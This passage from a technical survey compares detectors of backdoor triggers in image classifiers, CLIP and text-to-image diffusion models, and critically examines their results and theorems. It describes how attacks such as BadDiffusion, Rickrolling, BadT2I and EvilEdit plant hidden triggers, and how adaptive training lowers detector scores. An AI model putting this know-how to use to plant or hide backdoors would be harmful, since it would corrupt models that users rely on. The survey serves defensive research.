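
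TeCo needs only labels and no clean data, but without clean data a defender has no good way to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 1 everywhere, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly, a much weaker result than an AUROC of 0.94. The check is also slow, because one image can require up to 75 altered copies.

They also trained networks to react to corruption in the same way whether or not the trigger was present. For the BadNets patch, the mildest version of this training lowered TeCo's AUROC to 0.67 but also cut the trigger's success rate from 95% to 30%. For the sample-specific noise trigger, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while the trigger still worked on 92% of images and clean accuracy dropped only from 93% to 90%. The training is not a reliable way to evade TeCo, which kept an AUROC of 0.91 on two other datasets.

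### BBCaL: labels that change too early or too late

In *BBCaL*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) perturbed images only with random noise and looked for two opposite signs of a trigger. As with STRIP's blends, adding noise to a triggered image is equivalent to adding the trigger to a noisy image.

If an image contains an input-agnostic trigger, its label should stay the same until the noise is very heavy. A sample-specific trigger was made for the original image and may not suit the noisy version, so the label should change after only a little noise is added. The label of a clean image should change at moderate noise.

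BBCaL makes seven copies of the image with steadily increasing noise and finds where in the series the predicted label first changes. It flags the image if the change comes very early or very late. Like TeCo, it needs only the predicted labels.

On CIFAR10, Hu and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.91 for the BadNets patch, 0.90 for Blend, and 0.95 for both WaNet and ISSBA. The average over nine attacks was 0.91 on CIFAR10 and 0.84 on traffic signs and larger photographs. When they replaced the noise with blending, STRIP's own perturbation, but kept their two-sided score, the AUROC was 0.80 for WaNet and 0.76 for ISSBA, compared with 0.46 and 0.49 for STRIP. At least part of STRIP's difficulty with these triggers therefore seems to come from treating only stability as suspicious.

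Flagging both extremes causes false alarms, since some clean images are unusually fragile and others unusually robust. For the BadNets patch, BBCaL caught essentially all the triggered images with a precision of 0.85. Half the images in the test sets appear to have had triggers, because detectors that flagged everything had a precision of 0.5. If so, BBCaL flagged about 18% of clean images, far more than the 1% false alarm rate at which Gao and colleagues tested STRIP. At that rate, nearly all of BBCaL's alarms would be false in a service where triggered inputs are rare.

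### Triggers tied to a class or to a single image

Source-specific triggers defeat STRIP because they can stop working when the rest of the picture changes. Tang and colleagues tested whether STRIP would work if the defender knew the source class, which no real defender would. They blended each suspect image only with other pictures of that class. To catch 95% of triggered traffic signs, STRIP still had to flag 54.2% of clean ones, because overlapping two signs destroyed some of the features that the trigger relied on. SentiNet also failed, because a source-specific trigger often has no effect when pasted onto pictures of other classes.

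STRIP misses sample-specific triggers mainly when they are too faint to work after the image is blended with another. The table gives AUROCs for the newer tests on CIFAR10. The three SCALE-UP columns come from Guo and colleagues (2023), Hu and colleagues (2024) and Le and colleagues (2025). The TeCo and BBCaL columns come from the teams that designed those tests.

| Trigger | SCALE-UP, 2023 | SCALE-UP, 2024 | SCALE-UP, 2025 | TeCo | BBCaL |
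|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Faint picture over the whole image (Blend) | | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Visible pattern that differs for each image (IAD) | | | 0.97 | 0.91 | |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Faint noise that differs for each image (ISSBA) | 0.95 | 0.92 | | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Source-specific patch (TaCT) | | | 0.60 | | |
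| Source-specific pattern that differs for each image (SSDT) | | | 0.50 | | |

All three methods handle sample-specific triggers much better than STRIP does, though SCALE-UP did worse on the warp in later tests than in its early one. SCALE-UP is also weak on Blend, which should be easy for it because the trigger is input-agnostic. Hu and colleagues think scaling destroys the features of a pattern spread over the whole image. Le and colleagues similarly attribute the weakness to the cap on pixel values, which can alter the trigger.

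SCALE-UP does little or no better than guessing on the two source-specific triggers, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51 on traffic signs. The entries for TeCo and BBCaL are blank because neither team tested a source-specific trigger. There is some reason to doubt that these methods would do well, because such a trigger fails when noise or blur hides the object it depends on, which is also when the classifier's label for a clean image changes.

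### How the tests rank now

The scores from 2023 made SCALE-UP and TeCo look close to a solution, but newer comparisons put SCALE-UP well behind methods that look inside the network. Le and colleagues averaged AUROCs over nine attacks:

| Detector | CIFAR10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| TED++ | 0.97 | 0.96 |

IBD-PSC, by Hou and colleagues, amplifies the network's internal activity instead of the pixels, and TED++, Le and colleagues' own method, tracks that activity from layer to layer. TED++ was the only one of the four to detect both source-specific triggers, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 1.00. SCALE-UP came last on traffic signs largely because it scored 0.30 on the warp and 0.21 on another attack. Scores that far below 0.5 mean triggered images lost their labels more readily than clean ones, the opposite of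 the pattern SCALE-UP relies on.

*RPP* (2026), which also presents a competing detector, found the same order on ten attacks. With equal numbers of training images in each class, IBD-PSC caught 91% of triggered images on average, SCALE-UP 79% and STRIP 57%, with average false alarm rates of 10%, 21% and 17%. When the classes were very unequal, with an imbalance ratio of 200, the detection rates fell to 43%, 25% and 10%. Real image collections are seldom balanced, so the usual benchmarks probably overstate how well all three detectors work.

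The ranking is different for CLIP, a widely used type of model. CLIP turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings and classifies an image by finding the caption with the closest embedding. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, ran the older tests on backdoored CLIP models. With "banana" as the target class, STRIP had an average AUROC of 0.46, SCALE-UP 0.74 and TeCo 0.89. TeCo took more than ten hours to check 50,000 images, while SCALE-UP took nine minutes.

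Their own detector, BDetCLIP, alters the captions, not the image. For every class, a language model writes some sentences that describe it and one unrelated sentence. A clean picture matches the descriptions much better than the unrelated sentence. The gap is smaller for a triggered picture, because its embedding reflects a meaningless pattern more than any real object, so BDetCLIP flags pictures with a small gap. It had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the same models and took three minutes. It scored only 0.69 on BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, where STRIP did best of the four with 0.79.

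*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which adopts SentiNet's idea of looking for an influential region but does not use gradients. CLIPGuard covers one cell of the image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It then outlines the objects in the most sensitive areas, paints over each one, and checks whether the image still matches its predicted captions. If removing an object changes the result enough, CLIPGuard classifies the repainted image, so the user still gets an answer. In the best cases, this cut the attack success rate to 1.05% and left accuracy on clean images at 86.34%. However, covering the only dog in a clean image would also move the embedding a long way, and CLIPGuard has no equivalent of SentiNet's pasting test to tell the dog from a trigger. It relies on a threshold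 that the defender must tune for each dataset.

*BackdoorIDS* (2026), which covers image encoders more generally, reports that the trigger worked on 89.5% of the triggered images that the detector caught but on only 49.0% of those it missed, so the missed images were less likely to do harm. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the ten images that got past STRIP.

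## UFID: testing whether an image generator keeps producing the same picture

The detectors so far check models that interpret an existing image. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to models that create images. Its detector makes several altered copies of a user's input, generates a picture from each, and flags the input if the pictures are too similar. Three of the four authors also worked on BBCaL, the test that adds noise to an image and records when its label changes.

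### Diffusion models

UFID checks inputs to diffusion models, a leading type of image generator. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two opposite processes, one that gradually turns data into noise and one that turns noise back into data. In the basic version, known as DDPM, a training image x₀ becomes after t steps

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and aₜ falls from 1 to almost 0 as t increases. A network receives xₜ and learns to predict ε. To create a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for up to a thousand steps or more.

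An unconditional model has no other input, so it produces random pictures similar to those in its training data. A text-guided model, such as Stable Diffusion, also takes a written prompt. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors that steer the network at every step.

### Backdoors in image generators

In an unconditional model, the trigger is a pattern added to the starting noise. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, give the formula that an attack called BadDiffusion uses during training:

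xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε + (1 − √aₜ) · r

Here x₀ is the target picture and r is the trigger. At the start aₜ is 1, and only the target is present. By the end aₜ is close to 0, which leaves noise plus the trigger. The network learns to reverse this process as well as the ordinary one, so noise with the trigger leads back to the target and plain noise leads to an ordinary picture. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) explains that each step removes part of the trigger and adds part of the target, leaving no trace of the trigger in the finished picture. The attacker can use such a backdoor only if they can supply the starting noise.

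In a text-guided model, the trigger is usually in the prompt. The Rickrolling attack retrains the text encoder so that it encodes any prompt containing a Cyrillic "o" (which looks just like the Latin letter) as a different prompt chosen by the attacker. VillanDiffusion instead alters the network that removes the noise. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a prompt for a blue and yellow butterfly ends with the made-up word "mignneko", and the model draws a cat.

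STRIP doesn't work directly on image generators, because they don't produce class probabilities from which to compute an entropy. The backdoor's target may also be broad, such as any picture of a horse or any black and white photograph, so a detector can't rely on finding identical outputs. Prompts also can't be blended the way photographs can, because they consist of separate words.

### The causal argument

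Guan and colleagues justify their test with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a clean input, the graph has one arrow, from the starting noise to the picture, so changing the noise should change the picture.

For a triggered input, the attack is a confounder, a common cause of both the input and the picture. It puts the trigger into the input and has trained the model to produce the target in response. This creates a second link between input and picture, and Guan and colleagues argue that it dominates and the ordinary link has little effect. As in BBCaL, adding noise to a triggered input amounts to putting the trigger on a new noisy input, so the model should produce the target again. Unlike STRIP's blending, UFID's noise has a weight of only 0.01 and leaves the trigger at full strength.

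### How UFID checks an input

For each incoming input, the detector goes through these steps:

1. Make four altered copies. For an unconditional model, add fresh Gaussian noise with a weight of 0.01 to each copy. For a text-guided model, add a random phrase to the end of each prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. Generate a picture from the original input and from each copy.
3. Convert every picture into an embedding with a separate, ready-made image encoder, by default a version of CLIP.
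4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings.
5. Combine these similarities into one score, and flag the input if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, give the user the picture from the original input.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An encoder trained on many kinds of images gives two pictures of horses similar embeddings even if few of their pixels match, which lets UFID detect a backdoor whose target is a whole class of images.

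Guan and colleagues call the score "graph density", because they treat the pictures as points in a network and the similarities as the strengths of the links. Suppose that there are four pictures, which form six pairs:

| | Similarities of the six pairs | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered input | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.92, 0.94, 0.94 | 5.64 | 0.94 |
| Clean input | 0.85, 0.79, 0.83, 0.80, 0.84, 0.81 | 4.92 | 0.82 |

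With a threshold of 0.88, UFID would flag the first input and pass the second. The paper's formula divides the sum by 4 × 3 = 12, although there are only six pairs, which halves the scores to 0.47 and 0.41. Halving the threshold to 0.44 gives the same decisions. The formula also counts four pictures where the algorithm generates five, which again only changes the scale.

Guan and colleagues set the threshold using 20 clean inputs. They generate a picture from each input, compute each picture's average similarity to the other 19, and use the highest of the 20 averages. These are ordinary averages, so a defender who uses the printed formula has to rescale them.

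A more serious problem is that the threshold is based on how similar pictures from different inputs are, while the test compares pictures from altered copies of one input. Four pictures generated by adding different phrases to a prompt for a butterfly will often be more alike than pictures from 20 unrelated prompts. The threshold could therefore be too low, causing false alarms on clean prompts. Unlike STRIP, UFID also doesn't let the defender choose a false alarm rate.

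### What the theorem proves

Guan and colleagues support the causal argument with a theorem. They assume that clean pictures and triggered pictures both follow Gaussian distributions, with variances σc and σb. Their first lemma states that if the variance of the starting noise rises from 1 to ρ², the variance of the generated pictures falls to 1/ρ² of its earlier value. The theorem then assumes that

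σc ≥ σb + ρ²

and concludes that the new variances differ by at least 1. The proof takes one line:

σc/ρ² − σb/ρ² = (σc − σb)/ρ² ≥ ρ²/ρ² = 1

The theorem therefore assumes that clean pictures are already more varied than triggered ones, which is the difference the detector relies on. It shows only that some of this difference remains after noise is added.

The lemma also conflicts with the causal argument that added noise makes clean pictures more varied. In the lemma, noise makes both kinds of picture less varied and narrows the gap between their variances. For example, if the variances are 5 and 1 and ρ² is 2, they fall to 2.5 and 0.5, and the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.

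The proof sets ρ² to 2, which means adding noise as strong as the original. UFID adds noise with a weight of 0.01, so the variance rises only to 1 + 0.01² = 1.0001. The gap in the example would then shrink from 4 to 3.9996, so the theorem implies that the perturbation has almost no effect.

A corollary extends the result to the distance between pairs of pictures, but it assumes the pictures are drawn independently. UFID's pictures all come from nearly the same starting noise. Whether they vary as much as independent pictures depends on how the model generates them.

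### Why clean pictures differ

DDPM adds fresh random noise at every step, so it can produce different pictures from the same starting noise. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) reports that these pictures are highly diverse, and introduces DDIM, a faster procedure that can run without the fresh noise. In that case, the starting noise determines the main features of the picture.

The effect of fresh noise also depends on when it is added. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which introduced DDPM, describes stopping a run partway and finishing it several times with different random noise. When the run was split late, the faces shared features such as hair colour, pose and expression. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) found that changes to this noise had the largest effect when a picture already had a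 broad structure but its exact identity was still open.

Without fresh noise, small changes to the input have small effects. *CCS* (2025) shows that under DDIM, a slight change in the starting noise changes the image roughly in proportion. UFID gives its perturbation a weight of 1%. In an experiment in *Improved Immiscible Diffusion* (2025), a weight of 20% left the pictures almost unchanged, and even 30% changed the object in only a few of them.

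Guan and colleagues ran their unconditional tests on DDPM. If they used its standard random procedure, which adds fresh noise, the clean pictures probably differed because of that noise rather than UFID's perturbation. A defender could then do just as well by generating several pictures from the unaltered input. With a procedure that adds no fresh noise, the clean pictures would be nearly identical and hard to tell from triggered ones. The paper's ablation tests don't resolve this question because they vary the encoder, the number of copies, the number of clean inputs, the image size and the share of poisoned training data, but not the strength of the noise.

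This objection has less force for text-guided models, because adding "Iron Man" to a prompt is a large change.

### Results by attack

For the unconditional models, Guan and colleagues used 1,000 random noise inputs and triggered versions of them. For the text-guided models, they used held-out captions with and without the trigger. They trained each backdoor on two datasets: CIFAR10 and the face collection CelebA for the unconditional models, and captioned sets of faces (CelebA-D) and Pokémon for Stable Diffusion. These are the AUROCs:

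| Attack | Trigger | Target | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unconditional* | | | CIFAR10 | CelebA |
| BadDiffusion | Picture of glasses | One picture of a hat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, single image | Hello Kitty | One picture of Mickey Mouse | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, outside class | Hello Kitty | Handwritten 7s | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| TrojDiff, inside class | Hello Kitty | One class of the training data, such as horses | 0.98 | 0.96 |
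| *Text-guided* | | | CelebA-D | Pokémon |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | One picture of a cat | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Cyrillic "o" | "A drawing of a bird with blue eyes" | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Rickrolling, style | Cyrillic "o" | Black and white photographs | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Personalization | A special token for "dog" | A toy cat | 0.82 | 0.81 |

UFID works best when the target is a single picture and somewhat less well when it is a class or a style. A class target, such as horses, still stands out in an unconditional CIFAR10 model because the model normally generates images from all ten classes. The gap between clean and triggered inputs is smaller in a text-guided model because a clean prompt already limits the output to one subject.

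Personalization had the lowest scores. This attack uses only three to five images to teach the model to associate a token with the wrong object. The toy cat can presumably appear in many scenes, and the random phrases may change the scene even when the backdoor works.

The precision and recall suggest that the threshold was often poorly set. For the Mickey Mouse backdoor on CIFAR10, the AUROC was 1.00, so a better threshold would have made almost no errors, but the precision was 0.95 and the recall 0.94. With a different CLIP encoder, the AUROC stayed at 1.00 while precision fell to 0.83 and recall to 0.74.

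Those three figures can't all have their usual meanings, because with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, that precision and recall would limit the AUROC to about 0.96. The figures are consistent if Guan and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the clean and triggered classes, which would mean the detector misjudged about half of one class and none of the other. For Personalization, where precision was 0.73 to 0.76 and recall 0.72 to 0.77, UFID misjudged roughly a quarter of all inputs under either interpretation.

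The choice of encoder matters most for text-guided models. Against VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling on the Pokémon data, UFID's AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.68 with encoders trained on the ImageNet photo collection, but 0.89 to 0.97 with CLIP encoders. Guan and colleagues attribute CLIP's consistency to its training on a much wider range of images.

The UFID paper also tests a structural similarity measure, which compares images directly and needs no encoder. On CIFAR10 it did as well as an encoder for Mickey Mouse (1.00) and nearly as well for the handwritten sevens (0.98), but it scored only 0.84 for horses. An encoder can give two pictures of horses similar embeddings even when the pictures differ in structure.

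### TERD: recovering the trigger first

Mo and colleagues' detector, TERD, is a white-box method for unconditional models. It reconstructs the trigger from the model and then checks whether an input contains it.

During backdoor training, the error that the network learns to reduce includes a multiple of the trigger. The defender doesn't know this multiple because it varies between attacks. TERD therefore runs the network on two noisy inputs that contain the same candidate trigger and subtracts one prediction error from the other, which cancels the unknown term. It then searches for the candidate that makes the remaining difference small, with a penalty that stops the candidate from shrinking to zero.

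TERD searches for the trigger in two stages. It first estimates a rough trigger from the noisiest 1% of steps, where so little of the target picture is left that random noise can substitute for it. It then uses the rough trigger to generate an approximate target picture, and uses that picture to refine the trigger.

Once TERD has a trigger r, checking an input e is simple. Clean noise is centred on zero and triggered noise on r, so the detector flags e if it is more probable under the second distribution. When both have a variance of 1, as in BadDiffusion, this reduces to

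e·r > |r|²/2

where e·r is the sum of the products of corresponding pixel values. If the recovered trigger is exact, the false alarm rate and the miss rate both equal the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds |r|/2. For a trigger of length 10, that is about three in ten million. A pattern spread over thousands of pixel values can easily be that long, even if it is faint at each one.

Mo and colleagues reported that TERD made no errors on samples of 50,000 inputs, for three attacks. Recovering the trigger took 11 to 24 minutes, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the model, and each check took less than 0.003 seconds. TERD also scored 1.00 on every measure in Guan and colleagues' comparison. Guan and colleagues wrote that UFID trailed TERD by at most 8 percentage points in precision, 7 in recall and 1 in AUROC, but their table shows gaps of 10, 11 and 4 points on CelebA with a class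 as the target.

TERD depends on finding the trigger. When Truong and Le used it to decide whether whole models were backdoored, it was right for 91% to 97% of models with the attacks' default triggers, such as a grey box or small stop sign, but for 33% to 77% with harder ones, such as a large stop sign. TERD's input check uses the same recovered trigger, so it would probably also be less accurate with harder triggers. *BadRSSD* (2026) presents an attack that ties the trigger to the target in the model's internal representation. TERD's detection rate was 85% for BadDiffusion and 7% for the new attack.

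UFID doesn't need to find the trigger, so a hard-to-reconstruct pattern doesn't by itself prevent detection. It also works on prompts, which TERD leaves out because Mo and colleagues considered text triggers easy to remove by cleaning the text encoder or having a person inspect the input.

### The comparison with T2IShield

For text-guided models, Guan and colleagues compared UFID with T2IShield, which they call Shield. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. In a clean prompt, the maps for different words have different shapes. A trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own, because it has to suppress their meaning to produce the target.

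The simpler version of T2IShield measures how much the maps differ and flags a prompt if the difference is small. The version in the comparison uses the correlations between the maps to train a classifier on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. Guan and colleagues assume a defender who has no triggered examples.

| Attack | UFID precision | UFID recall | T2IShield precision | T2IShield recall |
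|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The table can't show whether UFID or T2IShield is the better detector, because their similar results come from different tests. Guan and colleagues copied T2IShield's figures from its paper because its code was unavailable. Those figures are averages over four triggers per attack, on prompts written by real users, whereas UFID's are for one trigger per attack, on face captions.

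T2IShield is much faster than UFID. It adds about 12 milliseconds because it uses maps that the model produces anyway, while UFID has to generate four more pictures.

### Cost and the number of copies

Guan and colleagues timed UFID on CIFAR10 with the Mickey Mouse backdoor. Without the detector, generating a picture took 0.82 seconds per input. Generating the extra pictures raised this to 1.56 seconds, and comparing them raised it to 2.10, about 2.6 times the original. Five times as many pictures took less than twice as long to generate, presumably because the model generated them in batches on powerful graphics processors. On a busy service with no spare processors, generation would take closer to five times as long.

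UFID uses four copies as a compromise, since detection results were stable above that number and each extra copy takes more time. Using more clean inputs to set the threshold also made the results steadier, but with very many, performance dropped slightly. The paper attributes the drop to noisy information. A simpler explanation is that the threshold is the highest average among the clean inputs, so adding more inputs tends to raise it, and a higher threshold lets more triggered inputs through.

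### When the target is as varied as ordinary pictures

UFID works only if triggered pictures are more alike than clean ones. Guan and colleagues state this condition and say that performance will be limited when the targets are as diverse as clean images. Mo and colleagues had criticised an earlier detector for a similar assumption, because an attacker can choose several different target pictures.

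Truong and Le measured how much this can matter in a test of whole models. They reconstructed the trigger, generated pictures with it, and checked whether these were much more alike than pictures generated from plain noise. When the attacker used multiple targets, the test classified only about 66% of models correctly and detected 52% of the backdoored ones.

BadT2I, an attack on text-guided models, is difficult for UFID to detect. In one version, the trigger is an invisible zero-width space that makes the model draw a bicycle when the prompt asks for a motorbike. The rest of the prompt still controls the picture, so the bicycles are as varied as the motorbikes would have been. Guan and colleagues found that UFID's scores for clean and triggered prompts were hard to tell apart.

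A second score, added to deal with such attacks, uses CLIP to measure how poorly the picture matches the prompt, as when the prompt says "motorbike" and the picture shows a bicycle. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.94 for this attack, 0.90 for a version that inserts a patch of pixels and 0.86 for one that changes the style, with 100 prompts for each. The added score doesn't depend on the outputs being similar, but it also counts against clean prompts that the model illustrates badly.

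Guan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about UFID and mixes ordinary pictures in with the target during training. As the share of ordinary pictures rose, UFID's detection got worse, but the outputs also stopped resembling the target, Mickey Mouse, so they concluded that the attack had failed. That conclusion applies to an attacker who wants one particular picture. An attacker who wants any violent image, for example, can vary the target and still get what they want. Other researchers later found much lower AUROCs for UFID on several text-guided attacks, including some that it had detected well in the original tests.

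## Detecting triggers when the generated pictures vary

Many backdoors in text-guided image generators change only part of the picture, so triggered pictures vary about as much as clean ones and UFID has little to detect. Newer detectors look for narrower signs, such as an object that keeps appearing when the prompt doesn't mention it, or a word that affects the network too strongly.

### Attacks that leave most of the picture alone

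*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides these backdoors into four kinds. One kind, which includes VillanDiffusion, produces a fixed picture whatever else is in the prompt. The other three replace an object, insert a small patch or change the style. BadT2I can use the same trigger, an invisible zero-width space, for any of these three changes. For example, the trigger can turn a dog into a cat, add a picture of a tower to the scene, or make the whole picture black and white.

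EvilEdit replaces objects without any training. The attacker directly edits the weights through which the prompt affects the picture, so that "beautiful cat", for example, produces a zebra. If the prompt describes a beautiful cat in the rain, the model draws a zebra in the rain. A user could easily type this trigger by accident, as they could "cool car", which *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses as the trigger in its tests of a newer attack, MasqLoRA.

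Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, compared the attention maps that these attacks produce. With VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling, the maps for all the words looked alike, which is the pattern T2IShield uses to detect a trigger. With EvilEdit, the maps looked like those of a clean prompt, except that the attention for "beautiful cat" fell on the zebra. Partial changes are therefore a problem for T2IShield as well as UFID.

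### UFID in later tests

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested UFID on eight attacks. With captions from the MS-COCO photo collection, UFID's average AUROC was 0.69, and that of their own detector, NaviT2I, was 0.96. With captions from Flickr and a slightly newer version of Stable Diffusion, the averages were 0.63 and 0.97. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured an average AUROC of 0.65 for UFID over five attacks.

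In this table of UFID's AUROCs, the original figures come from Guan and colleagues, the 2025 figures are the Flickr results, and the 2026 figures come from *Backdoor Sentinel*:

| Attack | What the trigger changes | Original test | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Whole picture | 0.94–0.96 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Whole picture | 0.90–0.91 | 0.67 | |
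| Rickrolling, style | Style | 0.87 | 0.45 | |
| BadT2I, invisible character | Patch | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BadT2I, sentence | Patch | | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Personalization | One object | 0.81–0.82 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| EvilEdit | One object | | 0.45 | 0.50 |

UFID still detects VillanDiffusion well, but it performs close to chance on most of the partial changes. The comparison for BadT2I may be unfair, because the original result of 0.90 also used a second score for pictures that don't match the prompt, and Zhai and colleagues describe only the similarity score. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture, UFID scored 0.48 even for the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling. Zhai and colleagues attribute this low score to the newer model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

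In the *BlackMirror* tests, average similarity was much higher for triggered pictures than for clean ones under some attacks, but almost the same under others. It was 0.82 for clean pictures and 0.94 for triggered ones with VillanDiffusion, and 0.80 and 0.93 with whole-prompt Rickrolling. With BadT2I it was 0.75 for clean pictures and 0.76 to 0.77 for triggered ones, and with Rickrolling's style attack it was 0.80 and 0.81. When the averages are that close, a threshold could separate clean pictures from triggered ones only if the scores within each group hardly varied.

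Scores that measure how well the whole picture matches the prompt, such as UFID's second score, do not help much either. When BadT2I replaced a dog with a cat, the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture fell only from 0.321 to 0.305, and when it inserted a patch, the similarity was 0.320. A picture of a cat on a bed near a window still matches most of a prompt for a dog on a bed near a window. Guan and colleagues' combined score did much better on BadT2I's object attack, but the test was small and used a different pair of objects.

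### BlackMirror: finding a mismatch that persists

BlackMirror is a black-box detector that compares the prompt and the picture object by object:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the generated picture five times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists.
2. The language model matches the two sets of objects, treating synonyms as the same. An object in both sets is "safe". An object only in the picture is "new" and one only in the prompt is "lost", and both are suspicious.
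3. BlackMirror removes safe objects at random from the prompt to make variants of it, and generates five pictures from them.
4. For each suspicious object, the vision-language model answers whether each of the five pictures contains it. BlackMirror converts the model's raw scores for the two answers, a for "yes" and b for "no", into a probability of "yes", eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).
5. It averages this probability over the five pictures, or the probability of "no" if the object is lost. It flags the prompt if the highest average is above 0.999.

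Suppose a triggered prompt asks for a dog on a bed near a window, and the picture shows a cat on the bed and a tree outside the window. The bed and window are safe, the cat and tree are new, and the dog is lost. BlackMirror removes the bed from some variants of the prompt and the window from others. The tree is missing from several of the five new pictures, but all five contain a cat and none contains a dog, so BlackMirror flags the prompt.

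The method relies mainly on the persistence check to avoid false alarms. When Li, Xu and colleagues left it out and treated any mismatch as a sign of a trigger, the false alarm rate averaged 93.1% and reached 100% for seven of the eight attacks. The rate was this high because ordinary pictures nearly always contain something that isn't in the prompt.

The vision-language model also checks the same pictures for patches (regions that look pasted in) and for styles that the prompt did not request, and BlackMirror tests whether these persist. A defender must therefore know in advance which kinds of change to check for. The method also relies on the trigger surviving step 3. If the trigger were an ordinary object that the model drew correctly, such as an umbrella, BlackMirror would count it as safe and might remove it.

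### BlackMirror's results

The paper mainly reports F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and so are high only when both are high. Over eight attacks, BlackMirror averaged an F1 of 89.5% and a false alarm rate of 15.1%, compared with 72.3% and 48.8% for UFID.

Two of UFID's eight F1 scores do not match the precision and recall given for the same attack. Recalculating them only changes the average to 72.1%, but the error could be in the precision or recall. The paper's text also gives BlackMirror a false alarm rate below 5% on object attacks for which its table lists 14.3% and 10.3%. The tests also appear to have been small. The rates for EvilEdit are all multiples of 1/29 and those for VillanDiffusion are multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 30 clean pictures for each attack. BlackMirror's advantage on partial changes is too large for these problems to explain,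 but differences of a few points mean little.

UFID still did better on VillanDiffusion, with an F1 of 90.9% against BlackMirror's 80.0%. BlackMirror caught every triggered prompt there but flagged 28% of clean ones. With a second set of targets, BlackMirror's average F1 was 88.5% and its false alarm rate was 11.0%. It did worst on a BadT2I backdoor that changed "motorbike" to "bike", catching only 52% of triggered prompts, perhaps because the language model treated the two words as synonyms.

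The threshold of 0.999 is strict. If the vision-language model's confidence is 100% for four pictures and 99% for the fifth, the average is 0.998 and BlackMirror accepts the prompt as clean. Lower thresholds cause many more false alarms. For the backdoor that turns dogs into cats, a threshold of 0.5 caught every triggered prompt but flagged half the clean ones, while 0.9999 missed half the triggered prompts.

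BlackMirror took about as long as UFID (25.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 24.0) because both spend most of their time generating the extra pictures. As with BBCaL, the false alarm rate is a bigger obstacle to using BlackMirror than its speed. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

### NaviT2I: measuring the effect of each word

A defender with white-box access can look for the trigger's effect inside the network, without waiting for a picture. Zhai and colleagues call the assumption behind STRIP and UFID "trigger dominance". To test it, they masked one word at a time and measured the change in the share of neurons whose output exceeded a threshold. Masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt had little effect in models with VillanDiffusion or Rickrolling backdoors. It had more effect in models with BadT2I or EvilEdit backdoors, so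 the trigger was not dominant there. With all four backdoors, however, masking the trigger had a larger effect than masking an ordinary word, especially in the first steps of generation.

A theorem in the paper explains why the prompt matters most at the start. It concerns an ideal model trained on a finite set of pictures, and assumes that the probability of any prompt given any picture lies between α and 1 − α. The difference between the model's predictions for two prompts is then at most of the order of

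(1/α) · exp(−1/(2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise at that step. As the noise falls, this bound shrinks very quickly, because the partly finished picture already determines the result. The theorem applies to clean and triggered prompts alike, so it explains why a detector should look early, but not why triggers stand out. Zhai and colleagues also switched between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through a run of 50 steps. The picture followed the earlier prompt even when the later one had more of the steps.

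NaviT2I checks a prompt as follows:

1. For each word that isn't a very common one such as "the" or "of", make a copy of the prompt with that word masked. (Strictly, the method masks tokens, which can be parts of words.)
2. Run only the first generation step on the original prompt and on each copy, with the same starting noise.
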